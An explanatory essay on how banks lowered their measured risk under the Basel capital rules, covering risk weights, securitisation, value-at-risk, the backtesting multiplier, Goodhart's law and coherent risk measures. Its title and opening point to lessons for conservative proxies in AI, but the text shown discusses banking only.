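# How Banks Gamed Conservative Risk Measures under the Basel Capital Rules, and What This Implies for Conservative Proxies in AI

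## Bank capital, measured risk and the reasons banks try to lower it

The Basel rules are international standards on how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes them, and member countries turn them into national law. Since 1996 the rules have let large banks measure some of their risks with their own statistical models, and the measured risk determines how much owners' money a bank needs. Regulators meant the measures to be conservative, so they focus on rare bad outcomes and add a margin. Banks still found ways to lower their measured risk without lowering their actual risk. This history is also relevant to artificial intelligence, where researchers sometimes train a system against a deliberately pessimistic score, hoping it will be hard to exploit.

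### What capital is and how a requirement works

A bank with $100 of loans might have borrowed $92 of that money from depositors and other lenders. The other $8 came from its shareholders, who bought shares or left past profits in the bank. This $8 is the bank's capital. If borrowers fail to repay $3, the loans are worth $97, the bank still owes $92, and capital falls to $5, so only the shareholders lose money. If borrowers fail to repay $9, the bank has $91 of loans and $92 of debts. The capital is gone, and the lenders, or whoever insures them, lose $1.

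Capital in this sense is a source of funding, and all $100 is lent out. Cash reserves are an asset, something the bank owns, and a capital requirement does not make a bank hold any. People often talk about capital as if it were cash in a vault. In a letter to US regulators, the Stanford finance professor Anat Admati (2024) cited a senator who had told a hearing that under new rules capital would sit "on the sidelines" when it could be funding loans.

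How much capital a bank needs depends on what it owns, since $100 lent to the US Treasury is safer than $100 lent to a restaurant. Regulators therefore give each asset a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts when they work out required capital. *Bank Capital Requirements*, a 2026 Congressional Research Service primer for Congress, gives the US weights as 0% for Treasury bonds, 50% for most first mortgages on homes and 100% for most loans to companies. A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by its weight. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current standard, *Risk-based capital requirements*, sets minimum total capital at 8% of that sum. Ordinary shares and retained profits must come to at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, and certain long-term debts that are repaid after other debts can make up part of the rest. So a bank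 needs at least $8 of capital for $100 of company loans and $4 for $100 of mortgages.

Now suppose the weight on the bank's $100 of loans falls from 100% to 50%, and the loans themselves do not change. Risk-weighted assets drop to $50 and required capital to $4. The bank can pay the spare $4 out to shareholders and borrow that amount instead. Or it can keep the $8 and double its lending:

| | Risk weight 100% | Risk weight 50% |
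|---|---|---|
| Loans | $100 | $200 |
| Deposits and other debt | $92 | $192 |
| Capital | $8 | $8 |
| Risk-weighted assets | $100 | $100 |
| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 8% | 8% |
| Loss that uses up all the capital | 8% of loans | 4% of loans |

If the loans really are half as risky as the old weight implied, the system is working as intended. But if only the measurement has changed, the bank has twice the exposure with the same capital, and its published capital ratio is unchanged.

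When a bank has little capital, its losses also spread to other banks. Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2013), in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation*, give the example of a bank whose capital is 3% of its assets. After a loss of $1 million, it must sell more than $33 million of assets to get back to 3%, while a bank with 12.5% capital would need to sell about $8 million to restore its ratio. These sales push down prices for every other bank that holds the same assets.

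### Why owners and managers prefer less capital

Banks like to judge themselves by return on equity, the year's profit divided by capital. Debt magnifies it. If a bank's assets earn a return ROA before interest, and it pays interest at rate r on debt D while holding equity E, then

ROE = ROA + (D/E) × (ROA − r).

Suppose a bank's assets earn 6% and its debt costs 5%. If equity is 10% of assets, the return on equity is 15%; if equity is 20%, the return is 10%. In a bad year, when the assets earn only 4%, the bank with 10% equity loses 5% of its equity and the bank with 20% breaks even. A manager with a return-on-equity target can reach it by using less equity, which takes no skill. As Admati and colleagues point out, a manager who earns 7% on assets with 20% equity reports a 15% return on equity, while a worse manager who earns 6.5% with 10% equity reports 20%.

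Limited liability gives the shareholders a further reason, because they can lose only what they put in. Suppose the bank with $8 of capital makes a bet that is equally likely to gain $10 or lose $20. The bet loses $5 on average, but the shareholders gain $10 half the time and lose only $8 the other half, for an average gain of $1. The lenders bear the other $12 of the loss. Ordinary lenders would anticipate this and charge more or refuse to lend. Insured depositors have little reason to, because a government fund repays them if the bank fails, and lenders to a very large bank may expect a rescue. The bank can then borrow cheaply whatever it does with the money, and this benefits its owners more as it borrows more. Tax law also favors borrowing, since in most countries a bank can deduct interest from its taxable profit but not dividends.

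Admati and colleagues argue that capital is costly to banks but not to society. Bankers say that using more equity raises a bank's costs and makes it lend less, because shareholders demand a higher return than lenders do. The reply is that shareholders demand more because they bear more risk, and each of them bears less when there is more equity to share the losses. In the example above, investors who wanted 15% when equity was 10% of funding should settle for 10% when it is 20%. The average cost of funding is then 10% × 15% + 90% × 5% = 6% in the first case and 20% × 10% + 80% × 5% = 6% in the second. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved the general result in 1958, showing that without taxes, subsidies and other frictions, the mix of debt and equity does not change what a firm pays for its funding. These frictions do make equity more expensive for a bank. But a dollar that the bank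 saves through tax relief or an underpriced guarantee is a dollar that taxpayers lose, so Admati and colleagues class the extra expense as a private cost rather than a cost to society.

Some economists disagree. Skander Van den Heuvel argued in 2008 that requiring more equity has a cost, because people value deposits and a bank that must fund itself with more equity may offer fewer of them. Admati and colleagues answer that his model includes no bank funding other than deposits and equity. In March 2010, deposits funded about 56% of US commercial banks' assets and equity about 11%, so banks could have replaced the remaining third with equity without reducing deposits. It is harder to find evidence that shareholders' required return falls as the formula predicts. Admati and colleagues concede that share prices are so volatile that estimating average returns to within a few percentage points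 would take hundreds of years of data.

Explaining why banks game the rules does not require settling this dispute. Admati and colleagues accept that a bank's owners lose something when it must hold more capital. That loss is enough to give the bank a reason to lobby for a percentage below 8%, or to try to lower its risk-weighted assets.

### Value-at-risk and what makes a measure conservative

Fixed percentages suit loans that a bank means to keep better than they suit its trading book, the shares, bonds, currencies and contracts that it holds to buy and sell and values every day at market prices. In the trading book, gains on one position may cancel losses on another, so the usual measure of risk is value-at-risk. If a portfolio's results on 1,000 days are ranked from worst to best, the 1% quantile is the point that separates the worst ten days from the other 990, and the loss at that point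 is the portfolio's one-day value-at-risk at 99%. *Is bank risk under-reported?* (Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, World Economic Forum, 2015) gives the example of a ten-day value-at-risk of $100 million at 99%, which means that the portfolio has a 99% probability of losing less than $100 million over ten days. A day on which the loss is larger than the reported figure is called an exception. A bank whose one-day 99% figures are right should have two or three exceptions in a year of about 250 trading days.

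If X is the gain on a position (negative for a loss) and α is a small probability such as 1%, value-at-risk is the smallest sum x for which P(X + x < 0) ≤ α. It can serve as a capital requirement because x is the least money a bank would have to add to bring the chance of ending up below zero to α or less. Value-at-risk depends on how often losses exceed x, but not on how far they exceed it. Two portfolios can both have a value-at-risk of $100 million even if the first would lose $110 million on its worst days and the second $5 billion.

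A conservative risk measure is designed to err on the side of overstating risk. A regulator can ask for a rarer quantile or a longer period, or multiply the result by a safety factor, as the 1996 rules did with a multiplier of 3 to 4. It can also average the losses beyond the quantile, which gives expected shortfall, the measure that the Basel Committee later chose to replace value-at-risk. Munari, Weber and Wilhelmy (2021) explain in *Capital Requirements and Claims Recovery* that expected shortfall is stricter in the sense that, at the same probability α, any firm that passes the test based on it also passes the one based on value-at-risk, while the reverse does not hold.

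All these comparisons take the probabilities of gains and losses as given, but under the Basel rules the bank estimates them itself. With a safety factor of 3, a bank that reports a risk estimate of $100 million must hold $300 million of capital, and one that reports $50 million must hold $150 million. Each dollar a bank cuts from its estimate therefore lowers its required capital by three dollars. The margin protects against an estimate that is somewhat too low by accident, but it also increases the bank's reward for reporting a low one.

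### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control, comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 economists at the Bank of England estimated equations that linked the amount of money people and firms held to incomes and interest rates. One of them, L. D. Price, judged the equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy", as Hacche recalled a couple of years later in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. In May 1971, according to *Competition and Credit Control*, a paper on the reform of that name, the Bank proposed to give up its direct controls on banks and steer them through interest rates and its own dealings in the market. The equations were "spectacularly wrong in 1972", as Needham (2011) put it in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, and money and credit grew extremely fast.

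Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, had helped to estimate the early equations. In July 1975 he presented two papers at a conference in Sydney, whose proceedings the Reserve Bank of Australia published. There he stated what he called Goodhart's law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that it was a humorous aside with no deep analysis behind it. He based it on the experience of several countries that had each chosen to control whichever measure of money had the steadiest past relationship with national income. By 1975 many relationships between money and national income had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust might explain this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measure that each country had chosen.

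Goodhart's explanation is that people whose behaviour the authorities are trying to control have a reason to change it so that the target is met. The authorities also want to be seen to hit a target they have announced, so they may ignore manipulation they notice. Luck could also explain part of the pattern. If a central bank tries several measures and keeps the one that best fits past data, some of that fit was luck, and the measure will probably do worse afterwards even if nobody changes their behaviour. The 1970s evidence is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

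The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure becomes a target, in this sense, when someone's reward starts to depend on its value. A bank that computes value-at-risk only to tell its managers how much they might lose tomorrow gains nothing from a figure that is too low. Once the same figure sets the bank's required capital, the bank gains from a low figure because it can hold less capital. British banks in the 1970s could influence the money supply but did not compile the statistic, whereas a bank that uses an internal model also does the measuring.

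### Lowering the number without lowering the risk

A bank can lower its measured risk through model choice, keeping the same positions but picking favourable data, assumptions or methods, such as estimating losses from a run of calm years. It can also use position choice, which means holding assets whose risk the measure misses or understates. The Congressional Research Service notes that before 2008 banks bought highly rated mortgage securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same risk weight. A third method is placement, which means moving the risk to an account, company or contract where it attracts a smaller capital charge. Banks did this when they set up separate companies to hold mortgage securities and guaranteed those companies' debts.

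It is often hard to tell whether a bank is gaming the rules, because the same outward act can be innocent. A bank that sells loans to an investor who will bear the losses has reduced its risk, and its required capital ought to fall. If it sells them to a company whose debts it has guaranteed, the losses can come back to the bank. One risk manager may fit a model to five quiet years because those years have good data, and so underestimate risk through honest error, while another may choose the same years because they produce a lower estimate. Fraud is easier to define. A trader who hides a losing position or enters a false price is deceiving the bank or its supervisor. Gaming, in the sense used here, works through choices that the rules leave open, although a bank that misleads its supervisor about why it made a choice is close to fraud.

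Banks' motives are rarely on record, so researchers look for patterns across many banks. A bank that cuts its risk will report a lower value-at-risk and still have exceptions on about 1% of days. Too many exceptions mean that the reported figure was too low for the positions the bank held. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng test whether exceptions become more frequent after a bank's capital has run down, when a low figure benefits the bank most. They compare each bank with itself over time to rule out plain lack of skill, and compare banks within the same quarter to allow for market shocks. Bad luck and a constant lack of skill should not produce this pattern. But a bank that has just lost a lot of money may also be holding positions that have become harder to model, and the comparison does not rule that out.

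## 1988 to 2003: fixed risk weights, then banks' own value-at-risk

### Five risk weights

In July 1988 the central banks of the Group of Ten, the main industrial countries, endorsed a common capital standard for their international banks. They wanted to strengthen banks and to stop those in lightly regulated countries from undercutting the others. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually known as the first Basel Accord, set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets and gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach it.

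The Accord had only five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Loans to governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, generally carried a weight of 0%, loans to banks in those countries 20%, and home mortgages 50%. Almost every loan to a private company carried 100%, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a steady manufacturer as for an equal loan to a firm close to failure. The Committee acknowledged that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements" and warned that a capital ratio, taken alone, could be a misleading guide to a bank's strength.

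The weights also jumped at particular points. A loan to a bank outside the OECD carried a 20% weight if it had a year or less to run and 100% if it had longer, so cutting the term from 13 months to 11 reduced the capital required on a $100 loan from $8 to $1.60. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review for the Basel Committee, compared lending to OECD and non-OECD countries with equal credit ratings. Lending to the non-OECD countries was more concentrated in short-term loans, as one would expect if banks were responding to the weights.

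### Riskier loans and securitisation

A bank that must hold the same $8 against any company loan gets the best return on that capital from the loans that pay the most interest, which tend to be riskier. Suppose a loan to a firm rated BBB earns the bank $1 a year after funding costs and expected losses, and a loan to a weaker firm rated BB earns $2. The BBB loan returns 12.5% on the $8 of capital and the BB loan 25%. Switching from BBB to BB loans makes the bank's lending riskier but leaves its capital ratio the same. Jackson and colleagues call this cherry-picking and describe it as the oldest way around the Accord.

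Banks could go further by moving their safest loans off their books. In a securitisation, a bank sells a pool of loans to a separate company, which raises the money by selling bonds to investors and repays them from the borrowers' payments. Investors want protection against bad loans, so the bank often promises to cover the first losses. Under the US version of the Accord, the bank had to hold capital equal to the whole promise, up to 8% of the pool. Suppose a bank sells $100 of credit card loans, which lose $2 even in a bad year, and promises to cover the first $3 of losses. The bank still bears almost all the risk, but its required capital falls from $8 to $3. Jackson and colleagues report that a promise below 4% of the pool could be enough to earn the bonds a good credit rating.

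Banks cut the charge further in two ways. If the separate company made the loans itself, so that the bank never owned them, regulators treated the bank's promise as an ordinary loan and required capital of 8% of the $3, or 24 cents. Other contracts contained no formal promise but gave investors the right to early repayment if the loans went bad, which protected the investors at the bank's expense and in some cases carried no capital charge.

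By March 1998 the ten largest US banking groups had more than $200 billion of securities outstanding from such programmes, excluding mortgages. This was more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans on average, and close to half at several of them. Banks also securitise to get cheaper or more varied funding, so not all of the $200 billion came from gaming the weights. Economists call these techniques regulatory capital arbitrage, and David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist who took part in the review, published a fuller account of them in 2000.

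The average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Some of this increase was probably real, since several studies found that weak banks rebuilt their capital faster when supervisors enforced a minimum. But securitisation could also raise the ratio while leaving the bank exposed to the losses. Banks' accounts did not show how risky the loans inside the 100% class were, so researchers could not establish whether the Accord had made banks take more risk. In one of the few attempts to study the effect of capital rules on risk, Frederick Furlong estimated that the riskiness of large US banks' assets doubled between 1981 and 1986, after the United States had introduced minimum ratios. Risk rose just as much at banks that already had plenty of capital, which suggests that something other than the rules caused the increase.

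### Why regulators turned to banks' own models

The 1988 Accord dealt mainly with borrowers who fail to pay. It had no common charge for the risk that shares, bonds or currencies in the trading book would fall in price. In April 1993 the Committee proposed such a charge, with fixed percentages for each kind of position. Under a standard method like this, a bank adds up its charges for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, even if its currency positions usually gain when its bonds lose.

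Large banks already ran value-at-risk models that took account of these offsets, and they asked to use them for capital as well. The Committee agreed in April 1995 and issued the final rule in January 1996, for adoption by the end of 1997. According to the Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), one aim was to encourage better risk management, and the Committee thought that letting banks count offsets would encourage them to diversify. Cherry-picking is also harder with a model that follows a bank's actual positions than with five fixed weights, because a riskier position ought to raise the model's risk estimate.

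Supervisors had to approve each model, and they attached conditions. The Basel Committee's *Market Risk Amendment* (2005), an updated text of the rule, requires a risk control unit that is independent of the traders and reports to senior management. The bank must also use the same model to run its daily business, including its trading limits. A bank that lowered its risk figure for the regulator would therefore also weaken its own controls, unless it tightened its limits to match.

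### The 1996 formula

Each day, a bank with an approved model had to hold

K = max( VaR₍t−1₎ , m × average of VaR₍t−1₎ … VaR₍t−60₎ ),

where VaR₍t−1₎ is the previous day's value-at-risk, the average covers the last sixty business days, and m is the multiplier. The multiplier is at least 3 and rises to as much as 4 if the bank's past figures have been too low. The bank calculates value-at-risk every day, at 99% confidence, for a price movement over ten trading days, from at least one year of past data.

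Suppose a bank's one-day value-at-risk has been $10 million for months. Banks could convert a one-day figure to a ten-day one by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which here gives $31.6 million. This conversion is exact if daily results are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero, because the variances of the ten days add. With a multiplier of 3, required capital is $94.9 million.

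The previous day's figure matters only when it is more than m times the sixty-day average, which is rare. So the average usually sets the requirement, and it moves slowly. If the bank doubles its positions overnight and its one-day value-at-risk rises to $20 million, the average after one day is $10.17 million and required capital rises by only $1.6 million. Because of the averaging, banks don't have to raise capital after every jump in the market, but they can also hold a large position for a few days with little extra capital.

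The other parameters add to the protection of the 99% level. The ten-day period allows for losses that build up before a bank can get out of a position. The Committee said it set a one-year minimum for the observation period because a shorter one might coincide with an unusually calm market and give a very low figure. A full year can also be calm, but the Committee had considered making banks use two observation periods and decided that the cost outweighed the benefit.

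The rule let banks use any type of model, any data period longer than the minimum, and their own estimates of how prices move together, subject to their supervisor's approval. Banks had offered little evidence that their models captured events that hit a single company, such as a default on its bonds, so for these the Committee required a charge of at least half what the standard method would give.

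The amendment also created a gap in capital requirements between the trading book and the rest of the bank. A three-month loan to a strong company required 8% capital. If the bank instead bought the same company's three-month debt securities and held them in its trading book, the charge for risks specific to that company was 0.25%. Jackson and colleagues noted in 1999 that this gave banks an opportunity to reduce their capital requirements by holding such debt in the trading book, though they thought it too early to say how many had done so. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) describes the wider pattern as almost lockstep, with new capital rules leading to new strategies, which in turn led to new rules.

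### The factor of 3

Banks disliked the multiplier most. Some told the Committee that their models were precise and needed no multiplier. The Committee replied that value-at-risk covers a single ten-day period, whereas capital has to last through a long stretch of bad markets. It also listed weaknesses in the models: extreme price movements are more common than the normal distribution implies, relationships between prices can change abruptly, and most models use end-of-day positions and ignore trading during the day. It concluded that a multiplier of 3 was "appropriate and reasonable" but gave no calculation.

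GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* defends the multiplier on the ground that capital should cover a longer period. Under the square-root rule, a bank that wanted to cover a full year's losses would need a factor of 5, because a year has about 25 ten-day periods and the square root of 25 is 5.

In 1997 Gerhard Stahl, a German bank supervisor, gave a mathematical argument for a multiplier of 3. He used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its average, whatever its distribution. If daily results have average zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of a result at least kσ away from zero is at most 1/k². If gains and losses are also symmetric, the chance of a loss that large is at most 1/(2k²). Setting this equal to 1% gives k = √50 ≈ 7.07. A bank that assumes a normal distribution reports 2.33σ, and 7.07 divided by 2.33 is 3.03. So multiplying the bank's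 figure by about 3 covers the 99% loss even if the bank has assumed the wrong shape for the distribution.

For realistic distributions this is a generous margin. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for markets with frequent extremes, has a 99% loss of about 2.61σ, only 12% more than the normal figure. But the argument assumes that the distribution is symmetric and that the bank has σ right. Without symmetry, the worst-case factor is about 4.3 even when σ is correct. With symmetry, if the bank estimates σ from a calm year and gets half the true value, the factor doubles from about 3 to about 6. The bound therefore protects against errors in the shape of a symmetric distribution but not in σ, and a bank that wants a lower figure can choose data that give a low σ.

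### Counting exceptions

To discourage banks from reporting low figures, the Committee tied the multiplier to backtesting. Every quarter, a bank counts its exceptions, the days among the past 250 or so trading days when its loss exceeded its one-day value-at-risk. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sorts the count into a green, a yellow and a red zone. In the table below, the capital column continues the example of a $10 million one-day value-at-risk. The last two columns give the chance of each count for an accurate model and for one whose figures cover only 97% of days.

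| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Required capital | Chance if the model covers 99% | Chance if it covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $94.9m | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $107.5m | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $110.7m | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $115.4m | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $118.6m | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $121.7m | 0.1% | 11.6% |
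| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $126.5m | under 0.1% | 22.1% |

The Committee chose the increases in the multiplier to bring a weak model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's value-at-risk figures cover losses on only 98% of days. Under a normal distribution the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. In the yellow zone the bank can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound, and supervisors may take an unexpected burst of volatility into account. In the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic.

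One year of data cannot reliably distinguish accurate models from slightly inaccurate ones. A bank whose value-at-risk figures cover 98% of days stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. Under a normal distribution, such figures are about 12% too low. The Committee's probabilities and multipliers imply that a bank understating its value-at-risk by 12% could expect an average multiplier of about 3.3, against 3.05 for an accurate bank. The higher multiplier would offset most of the understatement, leaving required capital about 4% lower. But the multiplier stops at 4. A bank that reported half its true value-at-risk would have about 30 exceptions a year and would still need a third less capital than an accurate bank, if its supervisor did nothing else. The supervisor's power to withdraw approval of the model is therefore what deters large understatement.

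Critics saw this weakness at once. A statement in *Panel Discussion*, from a 1996 debate about the amendment, objects that the framework treats 250 trading days as 250 independent experiments and leaves the consequences of failure vague and largely up to the regulator. Banks could also change the number of exceptions by choosing which profit figure to use. Value-at-risk covers the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, but trading results often include fees and gains from trading during the day. Steady fee income offsets losses and hides exceptions. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most of the US and international banks they studied tested their models on such results, which can let faulty models pass and significantly reduce required capital.

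### Pre-commitment: fining banks for a broken promise

In 1995, two Federal Reserve economists, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, proposed doing without approved models. Under their pre-commitment approach, a bank would state the largest trading loss it might make over the next quarter and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would pay a penalty. The supervisor would need to check only the bank's result for the quarter.

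A simple version shows the appeal. Suppose holding a dollar of capital for a quarter costs the bank k, and the fine is p dollars for every dollar of loss beyond the commitment C. The bank's expected cost is kC plus p times the expected excess loss. Raising C by a dollar costs k and saves p × P(loss > C), so the bank does best when

P(loss > C) = k / p.

If each dollar of capital costs 2 cents a quarter and the fine is $2 for each dollar of loss beyond the commitment, the bank picks a commitment that it expects to break in 1% of quarters. It uses everything it knows about its positions to choose that level. It gains nothing by understating its risk, because a lower commitment raises the expected fine by more than it saves in capital. The regulator controls how careful the bank is by setting only the fine rate, p.

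The regulator does not know k, and k differs between banks. A bank for which capital costs 6 cents would choose a commitment that it breaks in 3% of quarters. Limited liability is the more serious objection. A bank that has lost all its capital cannot pay a fine, so the fine cannot deter the losses that capital is there to absorb. A bank already close to failure could name a small loss, take large positions and leave the fine unpaid if they went wrong. Supervisors might also hesitate to fine a bank that had just lost a lot, and banks that expected them to hesitate would have less reason to be careful. Supporters could answer that a regulator could instead raise the bank's future capital requirement or publish the breach. The Federal Reserve invited public comment on the idea, but US regulators adopted the value-at-risk rule in 1996.

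### Early evidence that banks reported too much risk

The first studies with real data found that banks overstated their risk when allowed to measure it themselves, although the obvious worry had been that they would understate it. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien 2001, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002) used daily trading results and value-at-risk figures for six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Losses should exceed a 99% value-at-risk on about five days in 500, but only one bank had more than three of these exceptions. At four of the banks, the average reported value-at-risk was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the actual 99th-percentile loss.

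*Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found an even wider margin at the six largest Canadian banks, using daily figures from their annual reports. Losses exceeded value-at-risk on only two of 7,354 trading days, against an expected 74. If daily results were roughly normal, a value-at-risk exceeded so rarely would be about one and a half times as high as it should be.

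These counts reassured people because the banks seemed to be erring on the safe side, and the main complaint became that they held more capital than they needed. Berkowitz and O'Brien suggested several innocent causes. They noted that fees raised the reported profits, that banks often added up the value-at-risk of separate businesses as if losses in one never offset gains in another, and that models of such large portfolios needed many approximations. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, added that supervisors penalise a figure that is too low but not one that is too high. But the multiplier alone cannot account for the Canadian result, since raising value-at-risk by half raises required capital by 50%, while the worst backtesting penalty raises it by only 33%. Those banks may have cared more about the embarrassment of an exception,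 or may not have been short of capital.

Almost all the exceptions in the American data fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed, and the losses far exceeded the reported value-at-risk. At two banks, the average exception was more than two standard deviations of daily results beyond it. Berkowitz and O'Brien then compared the banks' models with a simple statistical forecast that used only each bank's past trading results and gave more weight to recent swings. The simple forecast gave lower figures on average and had exceptions on about 1% of days, and its worst misses were no larger than the banks'. So the banks' models overstated risk in calm months and adjusted too slowly when markets became volatile. The supervisors' backtest only counts exceptions over a year, so, as Manganelli put it, it has no power to detect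 exceptions that bunch together.

### Danielsson's corollary

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, saw a more basic problem than slow models. In a 2001 response to the Committee's plans for a new accord, he, Charles Goodhart and several other academics argued that value-at-risk treats market risk as independent of the banks, when their own trading helps to create it. When prices fall and become more volatile, measured value-at-risk rises. Under the 1996 formula, a bank whose value-at-risk doubles and stays there must within sixty business days either hold twice the capital or halve its positions. If many banks hold similar positions and sell together, prices fall further and value-at-risk rises again. A model fitted to calm years, when other banks were not selling, will then underestimate the losses.

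In a 2002 article, *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Danielsson turned this into a corollary of Goodhart's law, that a risk model breaks down once it is used for regulation. This can happen without any bank cheating, if the rule makes banks react in the same way at the same time. He also stressed how much the results of risk models differ, and *Model Risk of Risk Models* cites him along with Berkowitz and O'Brien on this point. Reasonable models can give very different figures for the same portfolio, and it may be impossible to tell which is best, so banks have wide scope to choose among them.

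The events of 1998 fit Danielsson's account only in part. The large losses did cluster within three months. But the daily results of the six US banks were only weakly correlated, with correlations mostly below 0.2 and still low between August and October 1998, though correlations of five-day results were about twice as high. The banks' reported value-at-risk figures did not move together at all, which is hard to reconcile with a common rule pushing every bank to sell at once. Evidence from six banks in one short crisis could not settle the question. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) later found that large banks' figures were highly conservative before the 2007–09 financial crisis, but that exceptions were excessive and clustered during it.

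## From 1999: how a value-at-risk limit can be met while possible losses grow

Danielsson and the supervisors who designed backtesting worried about wrong models, but *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), by the mathematicians Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath, described a problem with value-at-risk that remains even when the model is exactly right. Value-at-risk is a single point on the distribution of gains and losses. A bank can make the losses beyond that point larger, or divide them among several companies, without necessarily raising the figure.

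### Losses beyond the quantile

Suppose a bank takes a $1 premium for promising to pay $100 if a rare event happens. The bank gains $1 with probability 99.2% and loses $99 with probability 0.8%. Because the chance of a loss is below 1%, the bank could take $1 out of the position and still pass a 99% test, so its value-at-risk is minus $1.

If the bank makes the bet ten times as large, its value-at-risk falls to minus $10 and its possible loss rises to $990. The size of the payout doesn't affect value-at-risk, so a bank that promised to pay $1,000 for the same $1 premium would lose $7 on average and still report minus $1. Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of cases, is $79 for the original bet and $790 for the one ten times as large.

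If a bank has other positions, selling a small bet of this kind raises its value-at-risk, while selling a large one lowers it. Suppose the rest of its trading book has normally distributed results with mean zero and a standard deviation of $10, which gives a value-at-risk of $23.30. The test allows losses beyond value-at-risk 1% of the time, and the rare event accounts for 0.8 percentage points of that, so the bank's ordinary losses may exceed the figure only about 0.2% of the time. Before counting any premium, this raises value-at-risk to $28.80. If the bank sells one bet, the $1 premium reduces that to $27.80, still above the original $23.30. If it sells ten copies of the bet, all on the same event, the premiums reduce value-at-risk to $18.80, but the bank will lose about $990 more if the event happens.

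Backtesting would not catch this, because a loss of $990 counts as one exception, the same as a loss of $19. If these are daily figures, the bank has exceptions on 1% of days, as it should, and stays in the green zone as often as any bank with an accurate model.

Each bet also earns 20 cents on average. A trader who cared only about average profit and had to stay within a value-at-risk limit would sell as many as possible, because beyond a certain number each extra bet makes the limit easier to meet. According to *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), Gordon Alexander and Alexandre Baptista noticed in 2002 that the problem of maximising expected return under a value-at-risk limit may have no solution.

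### Diversification and the axioms of coherence

Now suppose the bank sells two of the original bets on two independent events. The chance that at least one event happens is 1 − 0.992² = 1.59%, which is above 1%. The bank has collected $2 and would pay out $100, so its value-at-risk is $98. It could instead have put the same money into one bet of double size:

| | One bet of double size | Two independent bets |
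|---|---|---|
| Average profit | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Chance of losing money | 0.8% | 1.59% |
| Largest possible loss | $198 | $198 |
| Chance of the largest loss | 0.8% | 0.0064% |
| Value-at-risk at 99% | −$2 | $98 |
| Expected shortfall at 99% | $158 | $98.64 |

Most people would prefer the two independent bets, since the largest loss is 125 times less likely, but a bank that wants a low value-at-risk would choose the single large one. The same is true of larger portfolios. A hundred independent bets have a value-at-risk of $200, while one bet a hundred times the original size has a value-at-risk of minus $100 and would lose $9,900 if it failed.

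Artzner and his co-authors proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet, and called a measure that meets all of them coherent. If X and Y are the gains on two positions and ρ is the capital that the measure requires, the conditions are:

- Monotonicity: if X is never greater than Y, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). A position that always does worse needs at least as much capital.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) − c. Adding c dollars of cash lowers the requirement by c dollars.
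- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ ≥ 0. Doubling a position doubles the requirement.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Two positions held together need no more capital than the same two held apart.

Value-at-risk meets the first three conditions but fails subadditivity, because it requires $98 for the two bets together and a total of minus $2 when they are measured separately. Expected shortfall meets all four.

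A bank relies on subadditivity whenever it divides a risk limit among its trading desks. If the measure is subadditive and ten desks each stay within $10 million, the bank stays within $100 million. Value-at-risk is not subadditive, so two desks that each have a value-at-risk of minus $1 can leave the bank with a value-at-risk of $98 without either desk breaking its limit.

Value-at-risk is subadditive when the results of all positions follow a joint normal distribution. In that case, value-at-risk at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations less the average gain, and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. Subadditivity can fail for positions with a small chance of a large loss, such as options that a bank has sold or a bond issued by a single company.

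Subadditivity also has critics, who point out that mergers can create risk. Suppose two companies each have $50 of capital and one loses $130. That company fails, its lenders lose $80, and the other company carries on. If the two had merged beforehand, the loss would have wiped out their combined $100 of capital. The lenders as a group would have lost only $30, but the sound business would have failed too, and its lenders would have shared the loss.

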